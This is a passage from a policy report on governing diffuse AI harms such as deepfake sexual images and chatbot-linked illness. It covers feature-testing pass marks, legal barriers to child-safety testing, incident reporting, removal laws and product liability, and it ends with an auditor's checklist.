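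For chatbots, the limit should cover only the extra illness that the product causes, which the company can estimate by randomly assigning users to two versions and comparing their rates of illness. A limit on all illness among users would punish a company for attracting people who need help.

### Testing a feature before release

Frontier frameworks mostly require tests when a company has a new model, but the surge in Grok's sexual images followed a new feature. A feature-level test would require the company to check again whenever it changes who can use a tool, whose pictures the tool accepts or who sees the results. The EU ban partly does this by directing regulators to consider a system's "user-facing functionalities" as well as its capabilities.

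The difficult part is setting the pass mark. If testers make *n* independent attempts to get a prohibited image and all of them fail, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about

3 ÷ *n*

If testers try 3,000 times to make a feature produce a harmful image and fail every time, the success rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If users make a million attempts a day, that rate still allows up to 1,000 harmful images a day. To be confident that there will be fewer than ten a day, testers need about 300,000 attempts without a success, which is practical only with automated testing. The pass mark should therefore depend on how many people will use the feature.

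Feature tests fail when users make requests the testers didn't think of, or when a company describes a new feature as a minor update to avoid the test. They also work poorly for slow psychological harm. To show that a rate of illness is below 1 in 100,000 a month, a company would need to observe about 300,000 users for a month without a case. It can do this only by releasing the feature in stages. If the service in the example started with 1 per cent of its users, it would expect about ten cases in the first month instead of 1,000.

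### When the test itself is illegal

Testers can quickly check whether an image model will undress an adult by using synthetic people or volunteers. They can't legally run the same test for children. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that US law prohibits creating or possessing child sexual abuse material, so it is illegal to test a model by trying to make it produce such material, even if the images are simulated. A test that found a serious flaw would also leave the tester with an illegal image.

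Kale, Portnoff and colleagues report in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that researchers have no standard dataset for evaluating models and no public benchmark for comparing filters. Even checking whether a model has memorised abuse images from its training data usually means prompting it to reproduce them, which breaks US law. The material can also traumatise the people who review it, so a rule that required more testing could itself cause psychological harm.

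Some proposed auditing methods never produce an image. Researchers might, for example, examine a model's internal workings to see whether it can combine the concepts of a child and sexual content, or study partial data cleaning with harmless substitute datasets. These methods are still being researched, so an auditor can't yet treat a good result as proof that a model is safe. For now, the auditor can check whether the developer screened its training data and whether its filters block known harmful requests before the model generates anything.

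Several governments have considered exemptions. The EU ban on systems that generate child abuse material does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence. EU criminal law lets member states allow that defence for purposes such as science and medicine, so a test that is lawful in one country may be a crime in another. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test models under strict conditions. OpenAI supports a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would protect companies that take responsible steps to detect and reduce such material.

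A testing exemption needs to be narrow, or offenders will claim to be testers. It should name who may test, require secure premises and the destruction of any images, and limit how much material each person sees. The exemption also makes little difference unless test results can stop a model's release. Kale and colleagues note that companies can publish a model's child safety measures and still release models that have none.

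### Monitoring and reporting after release

Reporting duties are the best way to find harms that no test predicted. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. It doesn't specify whether health includes mental health, but developers of the most capable models who sign the EU code of practice must report serious physical or mental harm within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. A user's psychosis after months of conversation could therefore be reportable, and so could the harm to the person in case C.

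The part about rights is less helpful for individual victims. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, would have limited reports to breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale. A company that considers each image separately could conclude that none qualifies. The Omnibus has also postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems.

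American laws on companion chatbots are more specific about psychological harm. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243 has imposed similar duties since January 2026, with extra protections for children, and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. From July 2027, it will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

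Like counts of abuse reports, that number could rise because companies get better at detection, and an operator that detects nobody will report zero. Voluntary reports have the same weakness, and the company also chooses the subject. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 and will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The report will be about preventing violence, so it may contain little about depression or sexual images.

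A reporting duty also does not reduce harm by itself. The service in the example could report all 12,000 cases accurately and change nothing, so the rule has to specify what happens when the number gets too high.

### Removal, platform duties and compensation

Other laws apply once an image exists or someone has become ill. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI forgeries. If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, which explicitly includes psychological and reputational harm. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

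Shultz and colleagues report that the UK has also adopted a 48-hour deadline, while EU law sets no fixed time. They argue that removal duties come too late and leave victims to find the images. The person in case A will never send a removal request, and the Take It Down Act does not prohibit making an image and keeping it private.

The UK's Online Safety Act puts more of the work on platforms. Ofcom expects each service to rate its risk for 17 kinds of illegal content as high, medium, low or negligible. Some of the service's duties depend on both this rating and its number of users. Under Ofcom's first codes, services with more than seven million monthly UK users should scan for known child abuse images if their risk is medium or high. Most smaller services should do so only if their risk is high and they have more than 700,000 users. This resembles a crude cumulative threshold, since it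 combines risk with reach. It fails if a service underrates its risk, and scanning for known images will not find newly generated ones.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI. It counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as personal injury. The person in case C could therefore qualify, but would have to show that a defect caused the illness. The passing anxiety in case B might qualify with a diagnosis. Case A would not, because the directive's preamble says a breach of privacy alone does not create liability. The prospect of many such claims could still give a company with 12,000 victims a year a strong reason to add safeguards.

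### A checklist for auditing a framework

An auditor also needs to know who is responsible for acting on the results. The EU code requires developers to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also requires them to give whoever holds these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

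The items below apply to a company's frontier framework together with any other policy that it relies on for diffuse harms.

| What to check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| The list of harms includes psychological and dignitary harm | Assessors record nothing for case A, or record a suicide but not the illness before it |
| The company adds up cases over a year | The largest recorded harm has one victim, however many people complain |
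| The total includes an estimate of unreported cases | The total falls after the company makes its complaint form harder to find |
| The company defines a case before it starts counting | The total falls because the definition changed |
| The count continues when the model changes | Each new version starts from zero |
| There is a limit on the rate as well as the total | A small app passes although its users cause or suffer harm unusually often |
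| The company publishes its weights and tests alternatives | The decision depends on one exchange rate that nobody has explained |
| For chatbots, the company estimates how much illness the product causes | It treats every ill user as a victim, or none of them |
| New features and new groups of users require a new test | A photo editor launches on the strength of an old test of the model |
| The pass mark depends on the expected number of users | Testers try the same 500 requests for a small trial and a worldwide release |
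| A lawful substitute exists for any test that would be illegal | The company leaves the result blank and releases the model anyway |
| People without an account can report harm | Only customers can use the complaint form |
| A named person can delay or withdraw a feature | Staff warned about the harm, but nobody had the authority to act |
| Crossing a threshold has a fixed consequence | The company "may consider" acting, or raises the threshold after crossing it |
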